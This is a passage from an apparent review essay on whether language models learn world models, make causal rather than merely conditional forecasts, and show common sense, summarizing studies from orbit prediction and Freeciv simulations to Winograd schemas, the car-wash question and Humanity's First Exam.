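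Liu and colleagues, however, chose the restriction to two positions because they knew that Newton's law determines the next position from the last two. They consider it a simple and general assumption that nature works locally, and in a loose sense it is. But the network given 100 positions predicted more accurately, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who didn't know the answer and chose the most accurate predictor would have chosen the network that fits Kepler's ellipses.

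Liu and colleagues also used an easier setting than the original, because all their planets circled a star of the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the stars ranged from half to five times the sun's mass. Two positions show a planet's speed but not how strongly its star pulls on it, so a network limited to two positions could not have worked out the force in that data. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes and did not test whether their network would use Newton's law when adapted to a new task.

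Supporters of the compression argument can attribute these results to the data. In both studies, the simulated planets did not pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse, and a network that learned only ellipses could predict as accurately as one that learned Newton's law. If some planets had disturbed each other's orbits, Newton's law would have predicted better than any fixed ellipse. This is a good reply, and it agrees with the taxi and Othello results, in which more varied data produced better models, but nobody has shown that such disturbances would have been enough for these networks to learn Newton's law.

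Overall, the evidence suggests that designers have to supply some of the right assumptions, at least when the data is narrow. This is a serious problem for forecasting social events. A physicist can guess how much of the past a planet's motion depends on, but nobody knows how much history a forecaster of bread prices needs. The last two prices aren't enough, because they don't show how much grain the merchants hold.

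### What the small experiments imply for larger models

These experiments are fairly direct evidence about narrow predictors. They show that a network can learn a hidden state from sequences alone, and that it can predict extremely well without learning the law behind the data. They are weaker evidence about the leading language models, which learned from physics textbooks as well as from examples. These models can also reason in words before answering, so they can apply a law that a probe might not find in their internal activity.

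Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version of the orbit test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general models from 2025. Each model saw 450 positions of a planet, with the true force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas that fitted them were simpler than before but still wrong. The models were not told that the numbers were forces. Anyone who guessed that the numbers were inversely proportional to the square of the distance could have calculated all the others from a single known value. The test therefore measured whether the models would recognize when to use a law they had certainly read about, not whether they knew it. The models are also more than a year old.

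*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can use what they learn about a new world from the prompt. The researchers arranged unrelated words in a grid and showed the models a long random walk between neighboring words. In four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, the internal representations of the words gradually came to match the grid. The models then saw examples of a rule, such as answering with the word two steps below, and had to apply it to a new word. The models were right at most about 40% of the time. When the researchers stated each word's coordinates, some models got more than 75% right on the smaller grid, so the rule was not the main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" if a probe can read it but it doesn't affect the model's response.

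GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in words before answering, did better when the words were arranged in a line. On grids, their accuracy fell sharply. The Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the grid was described to them, and they could often identify that a walk came from a grid, but they struggled to work out the grid accurately enough to use it. This test is a better guide to forecasting than the orbit test, because a forecaster often has to work out an unfamiliar situation from scattered reports and then answer a question about it.

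Language models can also encode information about ordinary language without using it in their answers. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tested a model with 14 billion parameters on sentences like "Anna promised Ben to leave", in which Anna is the one leaving. A probe got every case right, but the model got 79% right. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compared probes on Llama 3.1 8B with the model's own answers about which abilities a request called for. The probes were completely right and the model was not for 29.6% of requests, while the reverse was true for 3.6%. Part of that difference may arise because the probes were trained on the task, while the model saw only four examples.

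Some probe results for language models are also less impressive than they look. Garg rechecked a well-known claim that Llama-2 models contain maps of the world. The probes did much better than a program guessing from the spelling of place names for places around the world and in the United States, but spelling alone did about as well as the probe on the larger model for locations in New York City. Li and colleagues had warned in their 2025 paper on world models that simple counts of which words appear together already contain rough geographic information.

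There is also evidence on the other side. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes research on the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model represented the end of a line in advance and clearly used that representation to shape the words before it. This is only a small amount of planning.

A language model can also write its world model as a program, which anyone can inspect and run. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) asked current models to do this for games and for less clearly defined situations. All the models produced working programs for the games, but only 28 of 134 valid programs had exactly the same structure as the reference version. Those that differed usually had extra structure rather than missing parts. Some were probably reasonable alternatives, since a game can have more than one correct description. The programs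 for the less clearly defined situations differed more fundamentally. Of Claude's 11 programs, 10 included chance and so treated the outcome as uncertain, compared with 1 of 11 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

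## Whether forecasters know what would happen if something were changed

A voter or a minister needs to know what difference a choice would make. A forecaster can predict events very well and still get this badly wrong, as in the earlier example of the wheat export ban. A simple election shows how large the gap can be between what Pearl calls seeing and doing.

### An election result that predicts a weak economy

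Suppose that before an election there is a 50% chance that the economy is already slowing, although official statistics don't show it yet. Voters would notice a slowdown because work would be harder to find, so the opposition has an 80% chance of winning if the economy is slowing and a 20% chance if it isn't. Whoever wins, the chance of a weak economy next year is 70% if the economy is already slowing and 10% if it isn't.

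The opposition wins half the time. In 80% of the cases where it wins, the economy was already slowing, so the chance of a weak economy after an opposition victory is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 58%

After a government victory, the risk is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 22%. Both forecasts are correct, and an investor could use them on the morning after the election. But a voter who thought electing the opposition would add 36 percentage points to the risk would be wrong, since the winner makes no difference. To find the effect of the election result, the voter has to keep the chance of a slowing economy at 50% whoever wins, which gives a risk of 40% under either party.

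In symbols, if s is the state of the economy before the election, the two calculations are

P(weak | win) = Σ P(weak | win, s) P(s | win)

P(weak | do(win)) = Σ P(weak | win, s) P(s)

The first is a conditional forecast and the second a causal one. An opposition victory can even predict a higher risk while causing a lower one. Suppose the opposition has a recovery plan that would cut the 70% risk to 60%. The conditional forecast is then 50% if the opposition wins and 22% if the government wins, although electing the opposition would lower the risk from 40% to 35%.

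Language models give conditional forecasts of this kind when asked. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5 for the probability that AI causes a disaster with more than $1 billion in damage. The model's forecast was 62% if the US passed a law before the end of 2026 to pause training of the most advanced AI systems, and 8% if it didn't. The model gave the pause a 1.5% chance and reasoned that Congress would pass one so quickly only after some great shock, which would also make such a disaster more likely. It did not attribute the higher risk to the pause itself. FutureSearch considers the answer well reasoned but thinks the model was asked the wrong question.

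Prediction markets have the same problem. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes a hypothetical market in which Hillary Clinton's election predicts a nuclear attack on the US, only because both depend on whether Kim Jong-Un is still in power. This matters for futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies according to market forecasts of their results. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* argues that conditional probabilities are the wrong basis for decisions. Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem. No hidden cause could influence a decision made by lottery. This could work for small, frequent decisions, but no country will choose its government by lottery.

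Another remedy is to make separate forecasts for different background conditions. In the election example, a forecaster who considers a slowing economy and a sound one separately will find that the winner makes no difference in either. Astral Codex Ten reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute see causal forecasts as combinations of conditional ones. Ten yes-or-no facts about the background give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but manageable for an AI system. At least one company does something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out an important common cause or holds fixed something the decision itself would change, such as business confidence after the election.

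FutureSearch instead limits its causal forecasts to cases where one identifiable person supplies the context, will soon make the decision and can't easily reverse it. It prompts the model to imagine being in the room with that person and to forecast each option as a separate hypothetical. This should discourage the model from treating the decision as evidence about the world. The company says the results look as good as a great human adviser's, but it bases this on reading the model's reasoning, not on testing its accuracy.

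### Why a saved game can score a causal forecast

Such forecasts are hard to test because only one of the possible outcomes happens. If the opposition wins, nobody can observe the year that would have followed its defeat. Conditional forecasts can be scored when the condition comes true, but with a condition as unlikely as Claude's 1.5%, that would happen for only about one forecast in 67. Medical researchers can measure a drug's average effect by giving it to randomly chosen patients, but forecasters can't rerun an election to measure the effect of its result.

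Some tests that sound as if they avoid this problem do not. *SocietyBench* (2026) has models forecast what it calls counterfactual social worlds, which are five real events, including a geopolitical one and one about trade policy, with the names replaced and the dates shifted. These changes keep models from recalling what happened, but the events still unfold as they did in reality, so the score measures ordinary forecasting. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned how prediction-market prices move after news events. Users can give it an invented event and see the predicted change in price. According to the paper, the contrasts it measures are conditional, not truly counterfactual.

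A computer game can show what happens both with and without a change. Researchers save the game, copy the file, change one thing in the copy and run both versions. Any difference between the results comes from the change or from chance events, such as the outcome of a battle.

### ForecastBench-Sim

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests language models' forecasts using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. Computer-controlled civilizations found cities, develop technologies, trade and fight. A language model receives a report on the game at turn 60, with tables of each civilization's money, cities, technologies and armies, their histories and a series of maps. It then answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a given civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240.

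On ordinary questions, the average Brier scores of the nine models compared in detail ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The models had understood the reports, since they made almost no mistakes on questions whose answers were in them. But they were bad at foreseeing collapses. In their longest-range forecasts, they named sums that a civilization's treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below, and the treasury fell below them about half the time.

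In separate tests, the researchers then switched a civilization's government to a republic and added 500 gold to its treasury. They asked each model for a forecast with and without telling it about the change, and compared both forecasts with what happened in the altered game. All nine models came closer on average when told about the change, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

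A model might also change its answer just because a question contains the word "if". To check this, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score was 0.165, compared with 0.169 without any condition. With the real change to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, much worse than always answering 50%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model responded to the content of the change and not only to the wording. That seems right, but the forecasts were still poor. That score is compatible with the average gains if the altered games were so much harder to predict that a forecast ignoring the change would have done even worse. Because they tested only two interventions, the researchers call this part of their work a demonstration.

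### Three levels of task in CivWorldBench

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, built a much larger test on the same game. It has 475 worlds with 3 to 10 civilizations each, and four points in each world at which a model must answer questions. The model sees three reports spaced 20 or 40 turns apart, a summary of events between them and, for most tasks, each civilization's current plans. The researchers tested eleven language models on three levels of task:

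- Forecasting covers eleven quantities, such as money, population and military units, and events such as the capture of a city.
- Inferring hidden facts means ranking the civilizations by aggression, expansion, trade and building, and working out how often disasters strike and how expensive growth and research are.
- Predicting the effect of an edit covers eleven kinds of change, such as destroying cities, granting a technology or making a civilization more aggressive.

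The game stores the hidden traits as numbers, so the researchers know the right answers. They had to modify the game first, because several traits had little or no effect on how the civilizations behaved. For each edit, they ran one copy of the game with the edit, one with a placebo and two with no change. A placebo might raise a trait by 3 points instead of 90, or destroy small cities instead of large ones.

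The score for the size of an effect is

C = 1 − Σ|d̂ − d| / Σ|d|

where d is the real effect and d̂ the predicted one. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and someone who always predicts no effect scores 0. Suppose one edit really adds four cities and another removes two. A forecaster who predicts ten more and five fewer has both directions right, but the errors add up to nine cities against a total effect of six, so the score is −0.5.

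The table shows results for four of the models when the whole world was visible to them. The forecasting column gives the reduction in error compared with extending a trend line from the last two reports.

| Forecaster | Forecasting | Traits: pairs ranked correctly | Effects: direction correct | Effects: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend line, guessing or no effect | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 50% | 57% | −0.25 |
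| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 50% | 61% | −0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 54% | 65% | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 56% | 63% | −0.60 |

GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven at forecasting quantities, but it ranked the civilizations' traits no better than chance. GPT-5.6 Sol forecast quantities less accurately but ranked traits best. The differences on traits are smaller than they sound, because behavior in the game reveals little about a civilization's traits. Even a statistical program with much more detailed records ranked only 59% of pairs correctly.

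The results on effects are clearer. Ten of the eleven models got the direction right more than half the time. The exception, Nemotron 3 Ultra, gave many answers in an unreadable form, which counted as wrong. But all eleven scored below zero on size, so they would have done better by predicting that the edits would change nothing. Chance differences between the copies limit the best possible score to about 0.39, but they can't explain scores below zero, because a forecaster can always get zero by predicting no effect.

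The main problem was overreaction. Most models changed their forecasts about as much for a placebo as for a real edit. Among predictions in the right direction, 17% to 35%, depending on the model, were more than twice the real effect. Others were far too small, so dividing every prediction by the same number would not correct the errors. Some of the overreaction may be random variation, because a model often gives slightly different answers when it forecasts the same thing twice, and the score counts that difference as a predicted effect.

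This also makes the ranking on size hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5 came closest to zero, but it also changed its forecasts the least. It may have understood the edits better or just been more cautious.

### What rules and tools added

Li and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol a manual and a set of tools. The manual explained the game's rules and the computer players' logic, and described patterns from 447 other worlds. The model could take notes, run calculations and work out together its forecasts with and without an edit. It saw the same reports as before and was given no hidden facts about the world it was forecasting.

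The model's forecasting score rose from 0.27 to 0.37, the same as GLM-5.3's. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 70% on the hidden world rules and from 63% to 76% on the direction of effects. Its score for their size rose from −0.60 to +0.13, and it almost stopped reacting to placebos. The reports therefore contained enough information for useful causal forecasts, and the model could make them once it knew how the game worked. But as in the orbit experiments, people had supplied much of the knowledge that mattered, and nobody could write an equally reliable manual for an economy.

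A model can write some of the manual itself. The researchers gave a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, records of three complete games and had it write about 11,000 characters of notes. With these notes, its forecasting score on other worlds rose from 0.27 to 0.35, and its score for the size of effects rose from −0.51 to −0.28. The second score rose about as much for placebos, which suggests that the model got better at forecasting in general but did not learn to tell important changes from trivial ones.

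Writing a simulation also helped GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of five models tested this way. It scored −0.53 on size when it reasoned freely, −0.30 when it first had to predict intermediate states, and −0.24 when it wrote a program that simulated the world and ran it 50 times. The other four models did worse with a program. This part of the study is small, since GPT-5.6 Sol answered questions about only 30 points in the games.

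### Whether better forecasters give better advice

In another experiment, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next controlled a civilization and made a plan, then revised it either alone or with advice from one of four models. The researchers ran each plan four times for 20 turns in 36 worlds. The civilization's score averaged 1.40 points higher with advice from GPT-5.6 Sol than when Qwen revised the plan alone, and 1.28 points higher with advice from Claude Opus 5. It averaged 0.66 points lower with advice from Kimi K3, although Kimi was the best of the four at plain forecasting.

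None of these averages is clearly different from zero, but the gap between Claude and Kimi is, with a 95% interval of 0.55 to 3.54 points. The usefulness of the advice did not rise with forecasting skill here, but four advisers are too few to show which ability it did rise with. The two best advisers were also the best of the four at judging traits and the direction of effects, as one would expect if causal knowledge helps.

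In one case, the player had given up two undefended cities because it put the chance of losing them at 100%. Claude pointed out that this was a conditional probability, the chance of losing them if the enemy attacked, not the chance of an attack. It recommended spending the remaining gold on a defender for a third city. After 20 turns, the civilization had an average of 3.75 cities left, compared with 1.75 under the original plan. In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol put the chance of losing any city at only 7% but still recommended higher taxes and more defenses. The threat never came, and the lost research lowered the civilization's score by 8 points. The researchers chose both cases after seeing the results.

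### From a game to a society

Models that did well in the game also tended to do well at forecasting real events, which suggests that the game is a reasonable guide to forecasting ability. Li and colleagues combined the three levels into one total score and compared it with three leaderboards for forecasting real events. The correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match, though each was based on only four to six models. When the researchers pooled the comparisons, the correlation was 0.73 and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009).

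The researchers conclude that the total score can stand in for real-world forecasting ability. But in three of their four comparisons, a general index of AI ability matched the leaderboards slightly better than the game did, and the fourth comparison had only three models. The correlations may therefore mostly show that more capable models do better at nearly everything. Across the eleven models, the general index correlated strongly with forecasting (0.84) and with judging the size of effects (0.76), but hardly at all with judging traits (0.07). The result for effect size suggests that causal forecasts may improve as models become more capable. GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers tested on a smaller sample, had a total score of 36.6. Claude Opus 5, the best of the original eleven, scored 29.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.2 with its manual and tools.

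The leaderboards don't score causal forecasts either, so they can't show whether the causal part of the test carries over. Freeciv's civilizations follow fixed formulas. In the modified game, for example, a number between 10 and 150 determines how much resentment a civilization builds up before it declares war. Real leaders learn from past mistakes, bargain with their own parties and react to what others predict about them. Both research teams warn that their results may not transfer to such opponents.

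Tests in a game could understate or overstate how well language models predict the effects of real policies. The models have read far more about central banks and elections than about a modified version of Freeciv, so they may judge real policies better than edits to a game. But much of what they have read about policies mixes observed patterns with the effects of interventions, and a real economy has many more hidden causes than a game. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute's researchers hope that even if the real world is harder to forecast, the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts will be similar. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but nobody has tested it.

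### Conditional forecasts and consistency

Evidence on conditional forecasts of real events is limited. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested the AI models of the time on such forecasts about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The models seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement and think AI is still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions. They would not guess how it compares with an average smart person, and they are preparing a better test.

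Researchers can also check conditional forecasts without waiting for any outcome, because related probabilities must be consistent with each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes a check that P(A and B) equals P(A) × P(B | A). Suppose a forecaster gives an export ban a 50% chance, a price rise a 60% chance if there is a ban, and both together a 40% chance. Given the first two numbers, the last should be 30%. A trader could use bets at the first two probabilities to build, for 30 cents, a bet that pays $1 if both events happen, then sell it to the forecaster for 40 cents.

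Language models often break such rules, but this seems fixable. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether models update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the earlier probability of each hypothesis by how likely the new evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. They invented worlds of fictional proteins and laboratory tests so that models could not rely on memory. Models generally broke the rule when they answered without reasoning. Reasoning models calculated the right probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could also run code, they closely approximated probabilities that have no exact formula. However, the researchers had set all the probabilities in these worlds, while a forecaster of real events has to judge how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis.

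In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried to correct logically inconsistent forecasts on real questions. A language model might, for example, say that a candidate is more likely to win by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%, which is impossible. For each question, the researchers generated related ones, had GPT-5.1 forecast them all, and trained a smaller model to reconcile the forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them. This reduced logical inconsistencies by 82% to 90% and lowered the average Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. The score fell by less than a third as much when the researchers only moved the probabilities to the nearest consistent set, or when the trained model did not have the written reasoning. The reasoning therefore contained useful information that GPT-5.1 had not fully used in its probabilities.

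However, consistency alone does not make a forecast causal. In the election example, the conditional forecasts of 58% and 22% average to the overall risk of 40% and break no rule of probability, so a trader could not make a guaranteed profit from them. But a voter who mistook them for causal effects would still be misled.

### Whether correct forecasts rest on valid reasoning

A forecaster may also be right for bad reasons. In the Freeciv study, 4.7% to 9.5% of each model's predictions beat the trend line at the end of the period even though the predicted path to that point did not. In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in forecasts of real events. They collected 345 questions with known answers, on subjects such as politics, health and sport, and ran six language models on 120 of them as if on an earlier date, usually halfway between the question's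 opening and its outcome. The models' search tools showed only articles published before that date.

After each outcome was known, another AI system traced the events that had led to it and ranked them by importance. The researchers measured how many of the top five events appeared in a forecaster's own diagram of causes, and what share of the forecaster's sources the tracing system had also used. They left out questions that had opened before a model's training data ended. Without search tools, GPT-5.4 answered 69% of all the questions correctly, but only 53% of those that remained.

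Asking models to draw a diagram of causes did not make them more accurate. Without search, average accuracy was 58.7% with no diagram and 56.6% with one. With search, it was 68.8% with no diagram and 64.4% with one. Among the forecasts that used both search and a diagram, the correct ones included 10.8% of the key events and the incorrect ones 8.0%. The gap was larger for sources, of which 62.6% were relevant in correct forecasts and 48.0% in incorrect ones. Finding the right articles therefore seems to matter more than describing the right chain of causes.

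The results do not show that nine tenths of the reasoning behind correct forecasts was invalid, because an event counted as a match only if it had similar wording and a date within seven days. Many key events also happened after the forecast, so a model could include them only by predicting them. But even one day before the outcome, the models included only 14.4% of the key events. The reference diagrams are also not very reliable. Human reviewers accepted 68% of the events they checked and rejected 23% for factual errors such as a wrong date, and they did not check every causal link. Chi and colleagues therefore treat the diagrams as approximate references, not as proof of what caused each outcome.

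## Whether current models have common sense

Researchers usually test common sense with questions that nearly every adult can answer immediately. Language models have learned to answer one set of these questions after another. Each time, researchers have disagreed about what the scores mean, because a model may reach the right answer without the everyday knowledge a person would use.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

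The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the best-known of these tests, the Winograd Schema Challenge, in 2010. In one item, the test-taker reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and must say what is too large. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

Grammar doesn't settle the question, and Levesque tried to make sure that word associations wouldn't either. For example, his rules excluded a sentence in which a racecar passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The test used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a simple rule such as picking the nearest noun would be right only half the time. Doing well seemed to require knowing, for instance, that an object won't fit into a container smaller than itself. People got about 92% right.

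*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how machines caught up on the challenge's pronoun questions. Six programs entered the only competition, in 2016, and the best got 58% on a preliminary set, where guessing would get about half. Most of the others relied on hand-written knowledge that covered only the published examples, so they did no better than chance on new ones. In May 2019, a language model got 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1%. Developers had trained the successful systems first on very large amounts of ordinary text and then on many similar pronoun questions.

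Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original sentences, concluded with his co-authors that passing the test was not good evidence of common sense. Some sentences were easier than he had intended, because word associations give away the answer in 37 of the 273. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and someone has to get "it" repaired. "Roof" is the easy guess because people talk about repairing roofs much more often than trees. Models that chose the right noun also often failed to identify the right explanation for their choice. Kocijan and colleagues say they were wrong to assume that a machine must use common sense to interpret a pronoun because people do. Anyone who understands the trophy sentence can use the same knowledge to load a van, but the challenge didn't test whether a machine could apply its knowledge in this way.

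The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of question without solving the problem of understanding. His warning weighs against the suspicion that critics changed the standard after machines had met it. The criticism of the test is convincing, but it is much weaker evidence about the models. A flawed test can't show that they lacked common sense, and today's models are far more capable than those of 2019.

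### Problems with later tests

HellaSwag, a popular later test, asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models can often pick the same answer even when researchers replace the scene with irrelevant text. The answers must therefore contain clues.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether scores on HellaSwag and three similar common-sense tests predict performance on eight other tasks that need unstated knowledge, such as recognizing sarcasm or an indirect request. Across 23 models, the scores clearly predicted performance on only two of the tasks, reasoning about someone's false beliefs and following physical changes in a story. Even these links may reflect general ability, because no correlation remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed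 for model size, model family and scores on unrelated tests. Repaired versions of the common-sense tests predicted no better than the originals. But 23 models are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and none was among the leading models of 2026.

People also disagree about what is obvious. In Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, 2,046 people each judged 50 statements from a collection of 4,407. Only 12 of the 21 people who saw "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it. The researchers scored each person and model as

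√(consensus × awareness)

where consensus is how often they agreed with the majority and awareness is how often they correctly predicted what the majority would say. Of 35 models, most of them now old, 25 scored below the median person. But some of the statements were sayings or generalizations, which don't fit the definition of common sense as knowledge that nearly all adults share. Claude 3 Opus lost points for disagreeing with the saying about success, although it correctly predicted that most people would agree. The score measures how typical a model's opinions are at least as much as how well it knows the everyday world.

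### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a simpler question spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 meters away. Should they walk or drive? All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. In a later test of 53 models, only five consistently answered "drive".

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Model Says Walk* that a model might correctly answer "drive" either because it has worked out that the car must be at the car wash or because it tends to recommend driving. To tell these apart, they also asked about cases without the hidden requirement, such as going there to buy a gift card.

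The main test has 100 pairs of situations that differ by only a few words. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. The table shows how often people and four of the ten models chose the more demanding option, such as driving. An ideal respondent would choose it 100% of the time when the situation requires it and 0% of the time when it doesn't.

| Respondent | Requirement applies | Requirement removed |
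|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |

Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score in the first column, the only one an ordinary test would use, but the second column shows that it sometimes acted on a requirement that wasn't there. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro had a larger difference between the columns than people did, by about one percentage point. The comparison slightly favors people, because the researchers kept only situations on which most of the human raters agreed.

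Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers for seven openly available models. The right answer is "drive" at every distance, because the car must be there. Six models preferred walking at short distances and switched to driving between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The need to bring the car made them more likely to recommend driving, but not enough to outweigh a short distance. The seventh model got the right answer mainly because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 meters away.

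*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) found similar errors on 100 questions of this kind. One is whether someone whose internet is down should google the solution or call the provider. The best of eight models was right 80.3% of the time, but it answered only 74% of the questions correctly in every run. Tang did not formally measure how well people would do.

A model that recommends walking may not know that a car wash needs a car, or it may know this and fail to use it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second explanation is usually right. The researchers wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to fulfil, such as lighting a cigarette lighter 50 meters under water, and added numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized the problem and declined to go ahead only 54.8% of the time. But when the researchers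 asked models that had gone ahead about the relevant fact, without the original task, the models could often supply it. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem and still carried out the task in 44% of all cases.

These figures don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept requests that had fooled a strong model. They also report that changing the prompt greatly reduced the errors, but this may overstate the improvement. Every request in their test has a hidden problem, so a prompt that makes a model more suspicious will raise its score even if the model also starts objecting to sensible requests. When Li and colleagues tested three prompts on four models with paired questions, only one of the twelve combinations helped.

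### Humanity's First Exam

The most recent broad test of simple questions is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google researchers released on 24 November 2026. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four closely related ones. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what color the third letter is in each word of a neon sign.

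The researchers tested 18 models. On a single try, the five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. With four tries, they could solve every family of questions. But when a model had to be right on every try and on all four versions of a question, the five averaged only 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between what they could do with several tries and what they could do every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

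On average, the best models made no mistakes on 85.8% of the families, a higher share than if errors were spread evenly. A model with a 3% chance of getting each answer wrong, independently of the others, would get all sixteen answers in a family (four tries at each of four questions) right only 61% of the time. The errors must therefore be concentrated in certain families. If 3% of all answers were wrong, then about one answer in five was wrong in the families with mistakes.

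A model that completely lacked some piece of knowledge would fail nearly every time, apart from lucky guesses, so being right four times out of five suggests that it has the ability but doesn't use it reliably. But lucky guesses matter for some questions. A model that can't count the mugs has a fair chance of guessing "four" at least once in four tries, so the 100% score probably exaggerates what the models can do. People also make careless mistakes, and the fact that they get 8% of the Winograd sentences wrong doesn't mean they lack common sense. The distinction between missing knowledge and unreliable use may not matter much to someone who wants to leave a model to work unsupervised, because a wrong answer causes the same trouble either way.

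How the researchers chose the questions also affects the scores. They wrote one starting question for each family, tested it four times on each of five models, and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong. The exam therefore leaves out the many easy questions that models already answered reliably, so its scores understate how reliable the models are on easy questions in general. But the filter was not very strict. If all five models had a 95% chance of answering a question correctly each time, the question would still have a 64% chance of being kept. Some questions probably got in because of a single unlucky answer. The researchers chose the questions in May and June with models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so newer models may also have overcome some of the original weaknesses.

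The exam tests several abilities besides common sense. Only 16 of the 544 questions are about everyday physics, such as gravity or the fact that hidden objects still exist, and 8 are about cause and effect. Fifty-two test whether a model can follow strict instructions, such as rules about the format of its answer. The average score is good evidence that the best models still make elementary mistakes, but it doesn't show how often those mistakes come from a lack of everyday knowledge.

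### Errors in seeing

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, although only 58% of the questions include an image. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31% of the wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% from miscounting objects. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual questions than with text questions. A model that misreads a picture can reason correctly from the misreading and still get the wrong answer.

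Other tests from November 2026 showed the same weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses across models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. *TuringSpace* (2026) had models solve puzzles by clicking or dragging objects in three-dimensional scenes. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Across the leading models, 57.1% of failures came from misreading the picture, most often by misjudging depth. Even in puzzles that require mentally rotating or folding an object, misreading caused 35 of 63 failures. Seeing the results of their own actions often didn't help the models, because they misread those too.

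These results fit LeCun's view that language models learn too little from sensory data. But misjudging which of two boxes is closer is different from not knowing that a dropped box will fall. A person with poor eyesight may often misjudge distances but still know that dropped objects fall. Visual errors would be a serious problem for a household robot but matter much less for a forecaster that works mainly from written reports.

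### Whether common-sense databases still help

A database such as Cyc or ConceptNet could supply everyday facts that a language model lacks. Results on the Winograd challenge show that having the right facts in the right form is very useful, but that finding them is the hard part. Kocijan and colleagues describe a reasoning program that solved 84.2% of the sentences when people translated them into its formal language and supplied the background knowledge by hand. When another program did the translating, the reasoning program solved fewer than half.

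Fixed entries are also poorly suited to capturing how meaning changes with the situation. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a waiter who asks "Are you still working on that?" To a diner, this means "Are you still eating?", but to a cook with a late order it means something else. A database would need to record when "working on" something in a restaurant means eating it and when it doesn't. Language models handle such cases easily because they were trained on so many conversations.

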